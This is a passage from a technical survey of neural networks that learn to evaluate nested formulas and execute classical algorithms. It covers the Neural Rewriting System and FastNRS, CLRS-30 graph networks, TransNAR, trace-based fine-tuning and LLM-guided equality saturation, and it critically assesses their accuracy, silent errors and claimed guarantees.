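This reliability depends on how much of the algorithm its designers built in. The network still has to learn which symbols are brackets, how symbols combine and what each leaf formula equals, but the order of evaluation and the stopping rule are mostly fixed. The design needs fully bracketed formulas with at most three arguments per operation. Because it adds up symbols without recording their order, it cannot tell 5−3 from 3−5. The arithmetic test contained only addition and multiplication, but the Padua formulas include subtraction, so the network would need changes to handle them.

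Other designs run the loop outside the network. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) uses the language model GPT-2 first to locate the parts of an expression that can be solved and then to replace them with their values. The loop repeats with the shorter expression.

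## The Neural Rewriting System, which learns rules inside a fixed rewriting loop

The Neural Rewriting System (NRS) also runs its loop outside the network. One small transformer picks out a leaf formula, another computes its value, and fixed code replaces the leaf formula with that value and repeats the process. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, the Padua researchers who retested the Neural Data Router, introduced NRS in 2024 and a much faster version, FastNRS, in 2025. After training on formulas with at most three levels, both versions lost far less accuracy on deeper formulas than the Neural Data Router did. The networks learn where a rule applies and what result it produces, while people write the procedure that repeats these steps.

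### The 2023 precursor

*A Hybrid System for Systematic Generalization in Simple Arithmetic Problems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2023) describes a forerunner of the Neural Rewriting System, made of one transformer called the solver and a short program called the combiner. Given ((21-6)*2), the solver should output `15_(21-6)`, the result followed by the part of the formula it replaces. The combiner makes the replacement and passes (15*2) back to the solver. The loop ends when only a number is left.

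The training formulas had one or two operations and the test formulas had up to ten, nested so that only one leaf formula was available at a time. At each step, the software sampled 100 outputs from the solver, discarded any in the wrong format and used the most frequent of the rest. The system solved 63.4% of the formulas with ten operations, which corresponds to about 95.5% accuracy per step if every step was equally reliable.

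The loop greatly improved accuracy. On formulas with ten operations, the system with the loop got 74% of the characters in the answers right, compared with 40% for a transformer of the same size trained to output the final value directly.

### One formula through Selector, Solver and Combiner

In NRS, Petruzzellis and colleagues divided the solver's work between two networks, the Selector and the Solver. For the formula (12+(3-(4+5))), the first pass goes as follows:

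1. The Selector receives the whole formula and outputs (4+5), a copy of the last leaf formula in it.
2. The Solver receives only (4+5) and outputs 9.
3. The Combiner finds (4+5) in the formula and puts 9 in its place, which gives (12+(3-9)).

The second pass replaces (3-9) with -6, and the third replaces (12+-6) with 6. On the fourth pass, the Selector outputs 6. The Solver then outputs a special end symbol, and the loop returns 6.

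The Solver receives only a leaf formula or a plain value, so the depth of the original formula doesn't affect it. Only the Selector has to process inputs longer than those it was trained on. The Combiner has no learned weights. It slides the Selector's output along the formula, counts the matching symbols at each position, and makes the replacement where the most symbols match. It copies everything else exactly.

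The design relies on several properties of the rules. Each rule replaces an unbroken stretch of symbols with a shorter one, only one rule fits any given leaf formula, and the order of the steps does not matter. For example, if (4+5) occurs twice, the Combiner can replace either copy first.

### Position labels and a narrow attention window

A transformer's input includes a code for each symbol's position. If no training formula has more than 29 symbols, the network isn't trained on the codes for later positions and may respond to them unpredictably at test time.

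The Selector avoids this with label-based position codes, which Li and McClelland proposed in 2022. For a formula of L symbols, the software draws L different whole numbers at random from a range longer than any expected formula, sorts them and uses them as the positions. The 13 symbols of (12+(3-(4+5))) might get the labels 8, 31, 40 and so on in one run and different ones in the next. Even short training formulas therefore expose the network to codes from the whole range. The labels preserve the order of the symbols but not the distances between them.

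The drawback is that the same formula can produce different outputs in different runs. In the 2023 system, which used the same labels, a single sampled output gave the right answer for only 48% of formulas with one operation. The system reduces every longer formula to one operation before solving it, so this weakness affected those formulas too. With 20 samples, accuracy on one-operation formulas rose to 98.6%.

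The other change to the Selector limits its attention. In each layer of the encoder, the part of a transformer that reads the input, a symbol can attend only to itself and to k neighbours on each side. This suits the task because nearby symbols are enough to identify a leaf formula. Information can still travel further through several layers. For arithmetic, Petruzzellis and colleagues chose k = 1 and four layers for FastNRS, so information can travel four symbols in each direction, which is the distance from the opening bracket of (4+5) to the closing one.

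They measured the effect of the window by varying k in the FastNRS Selector, training three networks for each setting. In all four tasks, accuracy on deeper formulas was highest at k = 1 and fell as the window widened. Networks with wider windows still fitted the training formulas just as well and showed no sign of overfitting on new formulas of the same size, so tests at that size would not have revealed the problem. Evidently, several rules for finding leaf formulas fitted the training examples, and the narrow window favoured one that also worked on longer inputs.

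Adding layers instead improved accuracy on both familiar and deeper formulas. Extra layers also let information travel further, so longer reach alone cannot explain why wide windows reduced accuracy. The cause may be how many symbols a single layer can combine at once.

### Sampling, matching and cutting the formula short

NRS deals with the remaining errors by having the Selector produce many candidates, up to 1,000 per step in the 2024 tests. Each candidate gets two scores:

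- **Agreement** is the largest share of the candidate's symbols that match the formula at any one position. In the example, (4+6) matches (4+5) in four of its five symbols and scores 0.8.
- **Confidence** is the product of the probabilities that the Selector gave to the candidate's symbols when it wrote them.

The software discards every candidate with an agreement below 1 and uses the most confident of the rest. If none remain, the loop stops and reports a failure. Unlike the 2023 system, NRS does not count how often a candidate appears, so one confident output can outweigh hundreds of others.

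Agreement only shows that the candidate occurs somewhere in the formula. The string 3-(4 occurs in the example, so it would score 1 even though it isn't a leaf formula. Only a low confidence score could keep the Selector from choosing such a string as its final output.

The Selector's average confidence fell sharply on formulas much longer than those in training. For these formulas, NRS uses dynamic windowing, which divides the copies of the input into 20 groups and removes a different share from the start of the formula in each group, from 0% to 95%. For a formula of 200 symbols, the Selector also receives the last 190, the last 180 and so on, down to the last 10. The software compares the candidates from all the groups in the usual way. Cutting from the start is safe as long as the last leaf formula remains, which is why the researchers trained the Selector to find the last one.

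In the 2024 tests, NRS made many errors on algebra and on deeply nested formulas in general when it used only ten candidates per step. Using 100 or 1,000 candidates removed many of these errors, except on the deepest arithmetic and algebra formulas. Dynamic windowing then drastically reduced the errors on those formulas.

### How FastNRS replaces several parts at once

The FastNRS Selector labels each input symbol as part of a leaf formula or not, rather than writing out a leaf formula. This labeling takes a single pass through the encoder. In ((52×57)+(-74+77)), it should mark both inner formulas. The Solver then computes each one modulo 100, giving 64 and 3, and the code replaces both. The next pass reduces (64+3) to 67. NRS would need three replacement passes for the same formula.

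FastNRS saves many more passes on larger formulas. As the paper describes the arithmetic task, both arguments of every operation above the innermost level are themselves formulas, so a formula with n levels has 2ⁿ − 1 operators. A level-6 formula therefore needs 63 replacements, which NRS makes one at a time and FastNRS can make in six passes. The logic formulas have a different shape. At level 12, NRS needs 23 passes for them and FastNRS needs 12.

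Marking symbols also removes the need for agreement scores, because whatever the Selector marks is already in the formula. But the marks may be slightly wrong, so that the Solver receives a fragment such as 4+5) instead of (4+5). FastNRS therefore replaces a part only if the Solver's confidence in the result is above a threshold. The researchers expected the Solver to have low confidence on broken fragments because its training data includes none. If no result passes the threshold, the loop stops and reports a failure.

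The researchers set these thresholds by looking at confidence on the training examples. The thresholds are expressed as logarithms, equivalent to minimum probabilities of 99.5% for logic, 13.5% for arithmetic, 5% for algebra and 0.25% for ListOps. On the last three tasks, FastNRS can therefore accept a result even when the Solver gave it a low probability. The threshold may catch badly broken fragments, but it is a weak check on whether the Solver calculated correctly.

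### Training and test formulas

Petruzzellis and colleagues trained the Selectors on formulas with levels 1 to 3 and on every intermediate formula that arises while solving them. The Selectors' training sets ranged from about 238,000 different examples in logic to 840,000 in ListOps. The Solvers trained on far fewer, with 155 in logic and 30,510 in arithmetic. The test formulas went up to level 6, or level 12 in logic.

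The deeper test levels were not entirely new, however, because the researchers used separate formulas of levels 4 to 6 to choose the Selector's settings, including the width of its attention window. They fitted no weights to formulas of those levels, but they used accuracy on them to decide which trained networks went into the final test. Only logic was tested at levels deeper than those used for training and selection, at levels 7 to 12.

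A difference in supervision also complicates the comparison with the Neural Data Router. Both systems started from the same formulas, but the Neural Data Router learned only from final answers, while the NRS networks also learned which part of each formula to compute next and the value of that part. This supervision is closer to the execution traces used to train the Neural Programmer-Interpreter. The NRS's better results therefore reflect both its design and its richer supervision.

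### Results on one task and on four

When the researchers trained a separate system for each task, NRS and FastNRS were both far more accurate than the Neural Data Router on deep formulas. FastNRS did better than NRS on deeply nested arithmetic because its Selector found leaf formulas more reliably.

They also trained single systems on all four tasks together. The design didn't have to change, since every task has leaf formulas, values and an end symbol. NRS was slightly more accurate than FastNRS in this setting. Their accuracies were within a few percentage points of each other in logic and ListOps, and both stayed highly accurate in logic up to level 12. The gap was somewhat larger on some of the deeper arithmetic and algebra formulas.

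Training on several tasks made the NRS Selector better at finding leaf formulas in arithmetic. It also led the FastNRS Solver to make fewer mistakes in ListOps and algebra, but more in arithmetic. The four-task FastNRS seems to use a different confidence threshold for each task. If so, a person or extra code has to identify the type of formula first, which would be easy because the tasks use different symbols.

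The researchers compared the four-task systems with GPT-4 (GPT-4o, according to the paper's abstract) and o1-preview. They tested o1-preview, which writes out long reasoning by default, only on formulas with at least three levels.

GPT-4 was the least accurate of the four and did especially badly on deep formulas in ListOps, arithmetic and algebra. But in the 2024 tests it was almost perfect on the simplest formulas and sometimes did better on them than NRS. Petruzzellis gives exact figures for an earlier test on similar arithmetic formulas, in which GPT-4 gave one step-by-step answer per formula. With two arguments per operation, it solved 97% of formulas at level 2, 77% at level 3 and 63% at level 4. With up to four arguments, it solved 67%, 3% and 0% at those levels.

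o1-preview was much stronger. On some arithmetic and algebra formulas of intermediate depth, it did better than both NRS and FastNRS. On the deepest formulas in those two tasks NRS was ahead, and in logic and ListOps both systems matched or exceeded o1-preview. The paper shows these results only in charts. With 100 formulas per level, a gap of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

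Petruzzellis and colleagues suggest that o1-preview's decline on complex problems might point to "a fundamental lack of systematic reasoning capabilities". The decline alone is weak evidence for this, because even rare errors compound. To solve 90% of arithmetic formulas with 63 operations, a system needs to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. NRS and FastNRS also lost accuracy on deep arithmetic formulas, even though their loop is systematic.

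### Size and speed

The table shows how large the trained systems are and how long they took to process all the test formulas on one Nvidia A100 processor.

| Task | NRS parameters | NRS time | FastNRS parameters | FastNRS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3.0 million | 17 min | 2.5 million | 38 s |
| ListOps | 3.8 million | 8 h 24 min | 4.1 million | 32 s |
| Arithmetic | 10.9 million | 8 h | 8.7 million | 50 s |
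| Algebra | 9.9 million | 14 h 17 min | 8.8 million | 3 min 2 s |
| All four together | 18.7 million | 51 h 48 min | 15.1 million | 3 min 42 s |

On the four-task test of 3,000 formulas, NRS took about a minute per formula and FastNRS took less than a tenth of a second. FastNRS was about 840 times as fast, mainly because it runs its Selector once per pass instead of sampling many candidates and because it needs fewer passes.

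GPT-4 took about 11 hours on the same four test sets, generating ten answers per formula. NRS was slower than this far larger general model, though GPT-4's time also depended on OpenAI's servers. A system built from small networks can still be slow if its loop calls them thousands of times.

### Errors that stop the loop and errors that pass unnoticed

For someone who has to rely on the answers, it matters whether a failing system stops or returns a wrong result. Petruzzellis and colleagues sorted the errors into three types:

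- **Missing:** the Selector outputs something that isn't in the formula.
- **Malformed:** the Selector's output is in the formula but isn't a valid leaf formula, so replacing it damages the formula.
- **Solver:** the Selector finds a valid leaf formula, but the Solver gives the wrong value.

Missing errors make NRS stop, because no candidate has an agreement of 1. NRS usually does not detect Solver errors. If the Solver gives 6 for (3-9), the next formula is (12+6), which is well formed, and the loop returns 18. Later passes cannot reveal the mistake because each one starts from the current formula alone.

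In the 2024 tests, the Selector caused the vast majority of NRS's errors. In the 2025 tests, most Selector errors were of the "missing" type, and malformed ones were rare. NRS therefore typically fails in a way the user can see.

FastNRS cannot make missing errors, and it also rarely made malformed ones. Its Selector found at least one valid leaf formula on every pass in the tests. Nearly all its errors therefore came from the Solver, and these go unnoticed unless the Solver's confidence is low. The redesign made the system faster and sometimes more accurate, but its remaining errors are harder to detect.

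The 2025 paper shows the number of errors of each type only in charts, but Petruzzellis and colleagues give exact figures for the 2023 system. These figures show how sampling affects the balance between stopping and answering wrongly. The table covers formulas with ten operations, and its last column is 100% minus the first two percentages.

| Outputs sampled per step | Right answer | Stopped | Wrong answer |
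|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 76.5% | 14.6% |
| 20 | 55.2% | 11.7% | 33.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.1% | 34.5% |

With more samples, the system almost always found an output in the right format and rarely had to stop. Most of the additional answers were right, but the share of wrong answers also more than doubled. The answers it gave were right about 65% of the time with 100 samples, compared with 38% with one sample. Silent errors also occurred within the training range. On formulas with two operations, the system with 100 samples never stopped, but about 10% of its answers were wrong.

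The researchers also tested a stricter version that chose the most frequent output before checking its format. It stopped on 47.7% of formulas with ten operations. On simpler formulas, the two versions had similar accuracy, but the standard version stopped less often and made more errors in the values. Someone who could send unsolved formulas to another program might prefer the stricter version. Accuracy scores don't show this difference because they count a stop and a wrong answer as equally bad.

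### Does the loop provide guarantees?

Petruzzellis and colleagues write that the rewriting algorithm provides "strong guarantees on the reliability of the models", regardless of their implementation. The algorithm does guarantee that the loop ends with the right answer at any depth, provided that the Selector always outputs a valid leaf formula and the Solver always gives its correct value.

However, both conditions concern trained networks, and the researchers tested them only on samples. Without the conditions, the loop could run forever, because the published pseudocode sets no limit on the number of passes and a Solver could return another formula instead of a plain value. The loop by itself guarantees only that the code leaves everything outside the selected part unchanged and that NRS never replaces something that isn't in the formula.

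In arithmetic, checking the Solver on all 118,803 leaf formulas would quickly reveal any it gets wrong. If it got them all right, that would guarantee correct answers on every leaf formula, provided that the Solver always outputs the most probable symbol. The check would be informative because the Solver's training set covered at most about a quarter of these formulas.

The Selector is harder to check because of the random position labels that help it generalise. In FastNRS, the label for each symbol depends on only a few neighbours, but each neighbourhood can have an enormous number of different position labels, and the network's output might be different for some of them. Testing every possible neighbourhood once would therefore not be enough to verify the Selector.

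Ordinary code could replace the Selector in these four tasks. In a fully bracketed formula, a leaf formula is a bracketed span with no other brackets inside it, which a few lines of code can find. Together with a fully checked Solver, this code would make the system provably correct. But the result would be little more than a hand-written evaluator that uses a network to solve the leaf formulas. Petruzzellis and colleagues acknowledge that symbolic solvers could handle these problems, but they use the formulas as a controlled test of whether neural networks can learn to reason systematically.

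### Which problems fit the loop

The researchers list several limits of the design. The input has to be a sequence of symbols, which excludes data such as images. Each rule also has to act on an unbroken stretch of the sequence, but simplifying 3x+5y+2x to 5x+5y, for example, requires combining two terms that are not next to each other. The algebra task avoids this problem because all the monomials in a formula have the same letters.

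The four tasks also leave out rules with variables, which are central to term rewriting. With the rule x×0 → 0, an ordinary rewriter can reduce any formula multiplied by 0 to 0 in one step, however large the formula is. NRS has to compute the formula first, because its rules apply only to plain values. Rules like x×(y+z) → (x×y)+(x×z) don't fit the design either, since they copy whole subformulas and make the term longer.

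NRS also requires convergence, because it has no mechanism for comparing possible steps. It would have to choose among them if applying steps in different orders could lead to different results, or if some steps led to dead ends.

A suitable new task requires training examples that show the next leaf formula and its value at every step, but not a new set of hand-written rules. As with the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, generating these examples automatically requires a program that can already solve the task. The system's designers also chose how to split the input into symbols, which affected the results. FastNRS generalised less well on some tasks when its Selector read numbers digit by digit instead of as whole units.

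Most importantly, people designed the loop itself. The networks learn individual steps, but not that repeating them can solve a formula. Petruzzellis and colleagues name learning the algorithm from data as a goal for future work. They describe their system as more versatile than specialised networks and more reliable than language models. The claim of versatility is well supported, since one set of weights handled four kinds of formula, although all four fit the same loop.

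The second claim depends on which language models NRS is compared with. Petruzzellis already reported the results for GPT-4 and o1-preview in a September 2024 thesis, and warned there that the field was changing too quickly to draw firm conclusions about models like o1-preview. An arithmetic formula with 63 operations is short by later standards, given GPT-5's results on long sums. Newer models may well match or exceed NRS on these tests. They would still fail differently from NRS, because a language model has no Combiner to stop it when it copies part of the formula wrongly.

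## One network trained on many algorithms

The Neural Rewriting System can handle several kinds of formula because they all fit one hand-written loop, but no such loop is shared by tasks as different as sorting a list, finding the shortest route on a map and searching a text for a word. In the field of neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers train networks to carry out classical algorithms like these, often by having them imitate the algorithms' intermediate steps. At first they trained one network per algorithm, or per group of closely related ones. In 2022, a DeepMind team trained one network on 30 very different algorithms, and later researchers tried to give language models the same skill.

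### How a graph network imitates an algorithm

The networks in this field usually work on graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. A good example of an algorithm that suits them is Bellman-Ford, which finds the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node. Each node i stores an estimate dᵢ and repeatedly updates it:

dᵢ ← min(dᵢ, minⱼ (dⱼ + wⱼᵢ))

Here j runs over the neighbours of i, and wⱼᵢ is the length of the edge from j to i. If a node has neighbours with estimates 3 and 5, on edges of length 4 and 1, the candidates are 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 1 = 6, so its new estimate is at most 6.

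A graph network updates its nodes in a similar way. Each node has a state hᵢ, a list of numbers, and in simplified form one step computes

mᵢ = maxⱼ f(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ), then hᵢ ← r(hᵢ, mᵢ),

where eᵢⱼ describes the edge and f and r are small trained networks. To imitate Bellman-Ford, f mainly has to learn to add dⱼ and wⱼᵢ and reverse the sign, so that the maximum picks out the shortest route. The comparison of neighbours is already part of the design. Researchers call this kind of match algorithmic alignment. According to a theory that Keyulu Xu and colleagues published in 2019, a network needs fewer examples to learn an algorithm if its parts line up with the algorithm's operations.

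The same network can align well with one algorithm and badly with another. For example, the Floyd-Warshall algorithm finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes with the update dᵢⱼ ← minₖ (dᵢₖ + dₖⱼ). It keeps an estimate for each pair, so a network that stores information only on single nodes has no natural place for these estimates.

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) introduced CLRS-30, the standard test in the field. It covers 30 algorithms from a textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, and represents every problem as a graph, even problems about lists and strings. Each example includes the input, the answer and the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints. Networks usually train on problems with up to 16 items and are tested on problems with 64.

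### Thirty algorithms in one network

*A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which each algorithm has its own small encoder and decoder, but all algorithms share one graph network, the processor. At each step, the encoder turns the input and the current hints into lists of 128 numbers, the processor updates these lists, and the decoder predicts the next hints, which become part of the input to the next step.

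Earlier joint training had combined algorithms with almost the same structure, such as Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search, which is Bellman-Ford with edges of equal length. Ibarz and colleagues found that numerical problems that made a single algorithm hard to learn got worse when they trained on many at once. They therefore made several changes:

- The network always used its own predicted hints in training, as it has to do at test time. Earlier networks had received the correct hints half of the time. Of the changes that Ibarz and colleagues removed one by one from the joint network, this one had the largest effect.
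- The training problems varied in size, in the number of edges and in the length of the word to search for. Random position values replaced evenly spaced ones, much like the random labels in the Neural Rewriting System's Selector.
- Limits on the size of each weight update, along with smaller initial weights for numerical hints, kept training stable.
- The processor also computed information about pairs of nodes, which algorithms such as Floyd-Warshall need.
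- Training used segments of 16 steps instead of complete runs. This improved the joint network's average considerably, and only Bellman-Ford got worse.

They also tried a version of the Neural Data Router's copy gate. It helped networks trained on one algorithm but made the joint network worse, so they left it out.

The joint network matched the single-task networks on average. It did better than them on some algorithms and worse on others, but the paper shows its scores only in charts. The single-task networks averaged 76.0% on the larger problems, compared with 52.3% for the best earlier design. Their scores varied enormously:

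| Algorithm | What it does | Score at 64 items (80 for text search) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | explores a graph layer by layer | 99.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | finds shortest routes from one node | 97.4% |
| Insertion sort | sorts a list | 78.1% |
| Floyd-Warshall | finds shortest routes between all pairs | 48.5% |
| Depth-first search | follows each path to its end before turning back | 47.8% |
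| Heapsort | sorts a list | 31.0% |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt | finds a word in a text | 19.5% |
| Quickselect | finds the item of a given rank in a list | 0.5% |

The network did badly on Floyd-Warshall even though Ibarz and colleagues had added pair information with this algorithm in mind, so matching a network's design to an algorithm does not alone ensure that the network learns it.

The scores also overstate the networks' reliability, because they measure the share of output elements that are correct, not the share of answers that are entirely correct. If errors were independent, a network that got 97.4% of elements right would solve only about 18% of 64-node problems without a mistake.

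### The best results by late 2026

Most of the gap to a perfect score has since closed. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reached an average of 96.6% with one network per algorithm, and scored above 95% on most of the algorithms, including those for sorting and strings. The network keeps a state for every ordered pair of nodes. To update the state of the pair (i, k), it combines the states of (i, j) and (j, k) for every possible middle node j, then uses attention to weight the combinations. This resembles the Floyd-Warshall update, but the network learns how to combine the pairs and which middle nodes matter. However, the computation per layer grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

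*Attention at Absolute Zero* (November 2026) also uses pair states and reports even higher averages, 97.0% with one network per algorithm and 97.2% with one network for all 30. Choosing between two versions of the design for each algorithm raised the average to 98.0%, though some of these choices were made after the results were known.

These newer networks need less supervision. The ones in *Attention at Absolute Zero* train on answers alone. Yu and colleagues found that removing the hints improved FloydNet on most tasks, although ten of its 30 published scores come from training with hints. Generating the answers still requires a correct program, but the network does not have to copy that program's steps, so it may learn a different method. On one task, Yu and colleagues found states in FloydNet's layers that matched the textbook algorithm's, but they caution that this does not prove that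 the network executes the algorithm.

A high CLRS score is also weak evidence of performance on much harder problems. In the official Bellman-Ford test, the longest of the shortest routes in each graph has only 4 to 7 edges. *Attention at Absolute Zero* tests networks on a map of 250 towns, the farthest of which is 63 roads from the start. Three networks trained on Bellman-Ford had to name the previous town on the route to each town. Their best scores over 80 steps were 54%, 62% and 89%, and all three got worse if they ran for longer. Another version of the design got all 250 towns right in all three training runs. It passes only the yes-or-no results of comparisons from step to step, and it adds up distances by a fixed rule that its designers built in.

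Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also point out that CLRS-30 tests graphs only up to four times the training size, while a newer benchmark, SALSA-CLRS, tests graphs up to 100 times the training size. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the standard networks on SALSA-CLRS receive the number of steps the real algorithm takes at test time, so those tests do not show whether a network can determine when to stop.

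### What joint training costs and gains

In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, the first joint network averaged 96.9%, 0.2 percentage points below the separate networks. Its average rose to 97.2% after depth-first search was run for as many steps as there are nodes and the deadlines in a scheduling task were expressed relative to problem size. The separate networks did not have these changes, so their lower average does not show that joint training helps overall.

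Accuracy varied between algorithms, which the average doesn't show. On the scheduling task with the original deadlines, the first joint network scored 91.9% and the separate network 89.0%. The joint network remained weak on depth-first search, averaging 79.6% even with the extra steps; three training runs scored 71%, 76% and 91%. FloydNet's published score on depth-first search is 100%.

Algorithms can interfere with each other when one network is trained on them jointly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning*, illustrate this with a five-node graph. Breadth-first and depth-first search both start at node 1 and visit node 2. Breadth-first search then visits node 3, the other neighbour of node 1, while depth-first search continues from node 2 to node 4. A shared network therefore has to give different outputs for the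 same graph after the same first step. Across the training graphs, breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford shared 75% of their step labels, but depth-first search shared only about 30% with either.

Li and colleagues reduced the interference by using a branching network, in which similar algorithms share more layers than dissimilar ones. Their method uses the network's gradients to estimate which algorithms benefit from being trained together, then chooses the branches automatically. On 12 graph algorithms, the branching network did 3.7% better on average than the best network that shared all its layers.

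Joint training also takes a lot of computing time, which is wasteful for someone who needs only one algorithm. *Open-Book Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) instead trains a network on one algorithm while letting it consult examples from all 30. This came close to the effect of joint training, and beat it on most tasks, in about the time needed to train on a single algorithm.

### A language model that consults a graph network

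A graph network can only process problems in a fixed format, however many algorithms it learns. Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues tried to remove this limit in *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2024) by connecting a graph network to a language model. Their system, TransNAR, uses a small language model with 70 million parameters and a graph network trained on the CLRS algorithms in much the same way as the 2022 generalist.

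The language model reads the problem as text, while the graph network processes the same problem as a graph. Extra attention layers give each text token access to relevant information in the graph network's node and edge states. Information flows only from the graph network to the language model. The graph network's weights stay fixed because further training could destroy what it had learned.

Bounsi and colleagues trained TransNAR on CLRS-Text, a text version of the benchmark, with problems of sizes 4, 8 and 12, and tested it on sizes 10, 12 and 14. TransNAR did better than the same language model without a graph network on most algorithms, and by more than 20 percentage points in several of the eight families. Part of the improvement came from producing answers of the right length. On new sizes, the plain language model often made errors such as returning a sorted list with too few numbers,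 and TransNAR did so much less often. TransNAR did no better on four tasks that involve finding a position in a list, including binary search and Quickselect.

The language model had not trained on the test sizes, but the graph network had, since its training covered sizes up to 16. The results therefore show that a language model can use a graph network's knowledge, but not that the combination works on problems larger than those in either model's training data.

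TransNAR also needs every problem as both text and a graph. A person or another program has to translate the text into a graph first, and an ordinary implementation of the algorithm could then solve the problem exactly. Bounsi and colleagues excluded such implementations because they wanted to test the model's own reasoning. They suggest training an ordinary language model to imitate TransNAR, which would remove the need for the graph. They leave ambiguous problem descriptions to future work.

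### Training on traces in the style of a Turing machine

A language model can also learn algorithms without a graph network, by training on written traces of them. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, designed one trace format for 18 tasks, from long addition to shortest routes. For each task they wrote a Python program that solves the problem and prints its steps as it runs. The format has three rules:

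- The trace writes out every step in order, including each pass through a loop.
- Each step is small and contains no loop of its own.
- Each step starts by copying out the values it needs.

A Turing machine can overwrite its tape, but a language model can only add text at the end, so the values it needs may be far back. The third rule has the model copy those values before calculating with them, which separates finding them from using them.

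One example is a binary search for -5259 in a sorted list of 11 numbers, with positions counted from 0:

1. The range is 0 to 10. The trace copies all 11 numbers and the target. The middle number, at position 5, is 3514, which is too large, so the new range is 0 to 4.
2. The trace copies the five remaining numbers and the target. The number at position 2 is -4195, which is also too large, so the new range is 0 to 1.
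3. The trace copies the two remaining numbers and the target. The number at position 0 is -5957, which is too small, so only position 1 remains.
4. The number at position 1 is -5259, so the answer is 1.

The resemblance to a Turing machine is loose, since a real one reads a single symbol per step.

Hua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on short problems and tested it on longer ones. The table shows four of the tasks. Size is the number of digits for addition and the list length for binary search.

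| Task | Training sizes | Medium sizes | Accuracy | Long sizes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 10–30 | 31–40 | 92.5% | 41–50 | 86.5% |
| Binary search | 5–20 | 21–40 | 98.6% | 41–70 | 89.2% |
| Comparing numbers | 5–10 | 11–20 | 94.2% | 21–50 | 90.0% |
| Population growth | 1–10 | 11–25 | 90.0% | 26–50 | 84.4% |

These results are much better than the 24% and 35% that the same model scored on the long addition problems with two earlier trace formats. But accuracy still falls with length, and the longest test problems were only 1.7 to 5 times the size of the longest training problems. In binary search, the error rate rose from 1.4% on lists of 40 numbers to 10.8% on lists of 70, although the maximum number of steps rose only from six to seven. This suggests that the number of steps is not the only difficulty. Most of the extra errors probably came from copying the longer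 lists or finding their middle.

All three rules contributed to the results, though by different amounts. On long problems in a task based on recursion, accuracy was 87% with the full format and 31% without the first rule. Leaving out the copying made little difference on the task of comparing numbers. Replacing some short training examples with longer ones quickly raised accuracy on most of the tasks where there was still room for improvement, but it also made the longer problems in-distribution.

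The format is general, but training on one task barely improved performance on others, even those based on the same kind of algorithm, and each new task needs its own program to generate traces. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that some closed models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, could already solve these problems well. The training therefore helps a small open model catch up. Lima and colleagues instead prompted models to follow rules for machines the models had not trained on.

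### Is there more than a measured accuracy?

Test scores are the only reason to trust an answer from the 2022 generalist, FloydNet, TransNAR or Hua and colleagues' model. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete networks are an exception because finite checks also support their answers. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the evidence that networks can emulate classical algorithms compelling but mostly empirical, with theoretical results that apply to particular designs.

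*Attention at Absolute Zero* proves that if one of its networks receives numbers only through comparisons, replacing them with other numbers in the same order cannot change the answer. For instance, the network must treat the list 2, 5, 3 the same as 20, 900, 31. This holds for every input, but the network could still be wrong about both lists. The version that reads the numbers directly has no such guarantee. In one Bellman-Ford test, changes that should not have affected its answers altered up to 636 of 2,048.

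The same work contains full proofs of correctness for 23 small trained networks that decide whether one person is another's ancestor. A language model first reads each statement, such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the small network then chains the relations together. Because each network amounts to a finite table, two finite checks can prove it correct for any number of statements, as long as the family relations contain no cycles and the language model has read them correctly. The network trained on all 30 algorithms carries real numbers from step to step, so these checks do not cover it.

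## A language model that steers a rewriting engine

*Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models* (Peng, Ji and Xiong, 2025) presents LGuess, a system designed for problems in which the rewrite rules do not lead to an answer by themselves. A conventional program, the engine, carries out every rewriting step, and a language model only chooses the more promising of two intermediate results. A poor choice can keep LGuess from finding a good answer, but it cannot make the answer false if the rewrite rules are correct. When a network carries out the steps itself, as in the Neural Rewriting System, one mistake can produce a wrong answer that looks right.

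### When rewriting becomes a search

A convergent system needs no search, because every order of steps leads to the same normal form. Adding the commutative law, a+b → b+a, makes the system non-convergent, because it can rewrite x+y to y+x and back forever. But leaving out commutativity can block other rules. For example, the factoring rule a·c + b·c → (a+b)·c matches x·z + y·z but not z·x + y·z. A program must first use the commutative law for products to swap z and x, and the swap brings no visible benefit at the time.

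A program that accepts only steps that shorten the expression can therefore get stuck (Kœhler, Trinder and Steuwer, 2021, *Sketch-Guided Equality Saturation*). Ordinary rewriting also discards the old expression at every step, so a bad choice may be hard to undo. *egg* (Willsey, Nandi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of (a×2)/2. A compiler might replace a×2 with a≪1, a faster operation that shifts a's binary digits one place to the left. The result, (a≪1)/2, no longer contains the two 2s that would have cancelled to leave a.

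### E-graphs and equality saturation

Equality saturation avoids these problems by keeping every version of an expression in an e-graph, a data structure from the late 1970s that groups equal expressions into e-classes. Each e-class is a set of e-nodes. An e-node is a single operator, number or variable, with pointers to the e-classes of its arguments.

For (a×2)/2, the e-graph starts with four e-classes, one each for a, 2, a×2 and the whole expression. The rules then change it as follows:

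1. x×2 → x≪1 adds a≪1 to the e-class of a×2, so both versions remain available.
2. (x×y)/z → x×(y/z) adds a×(2/2) to the e-class of the whole expression.
3. x/x → 1, which is valid here because 2 is not zero, merges the e-class of 2/2 with that of 1. The expression a×(2/2) now also counts as a×1.
4. x×1 → x merges the e-class of the whole expression with that of a.

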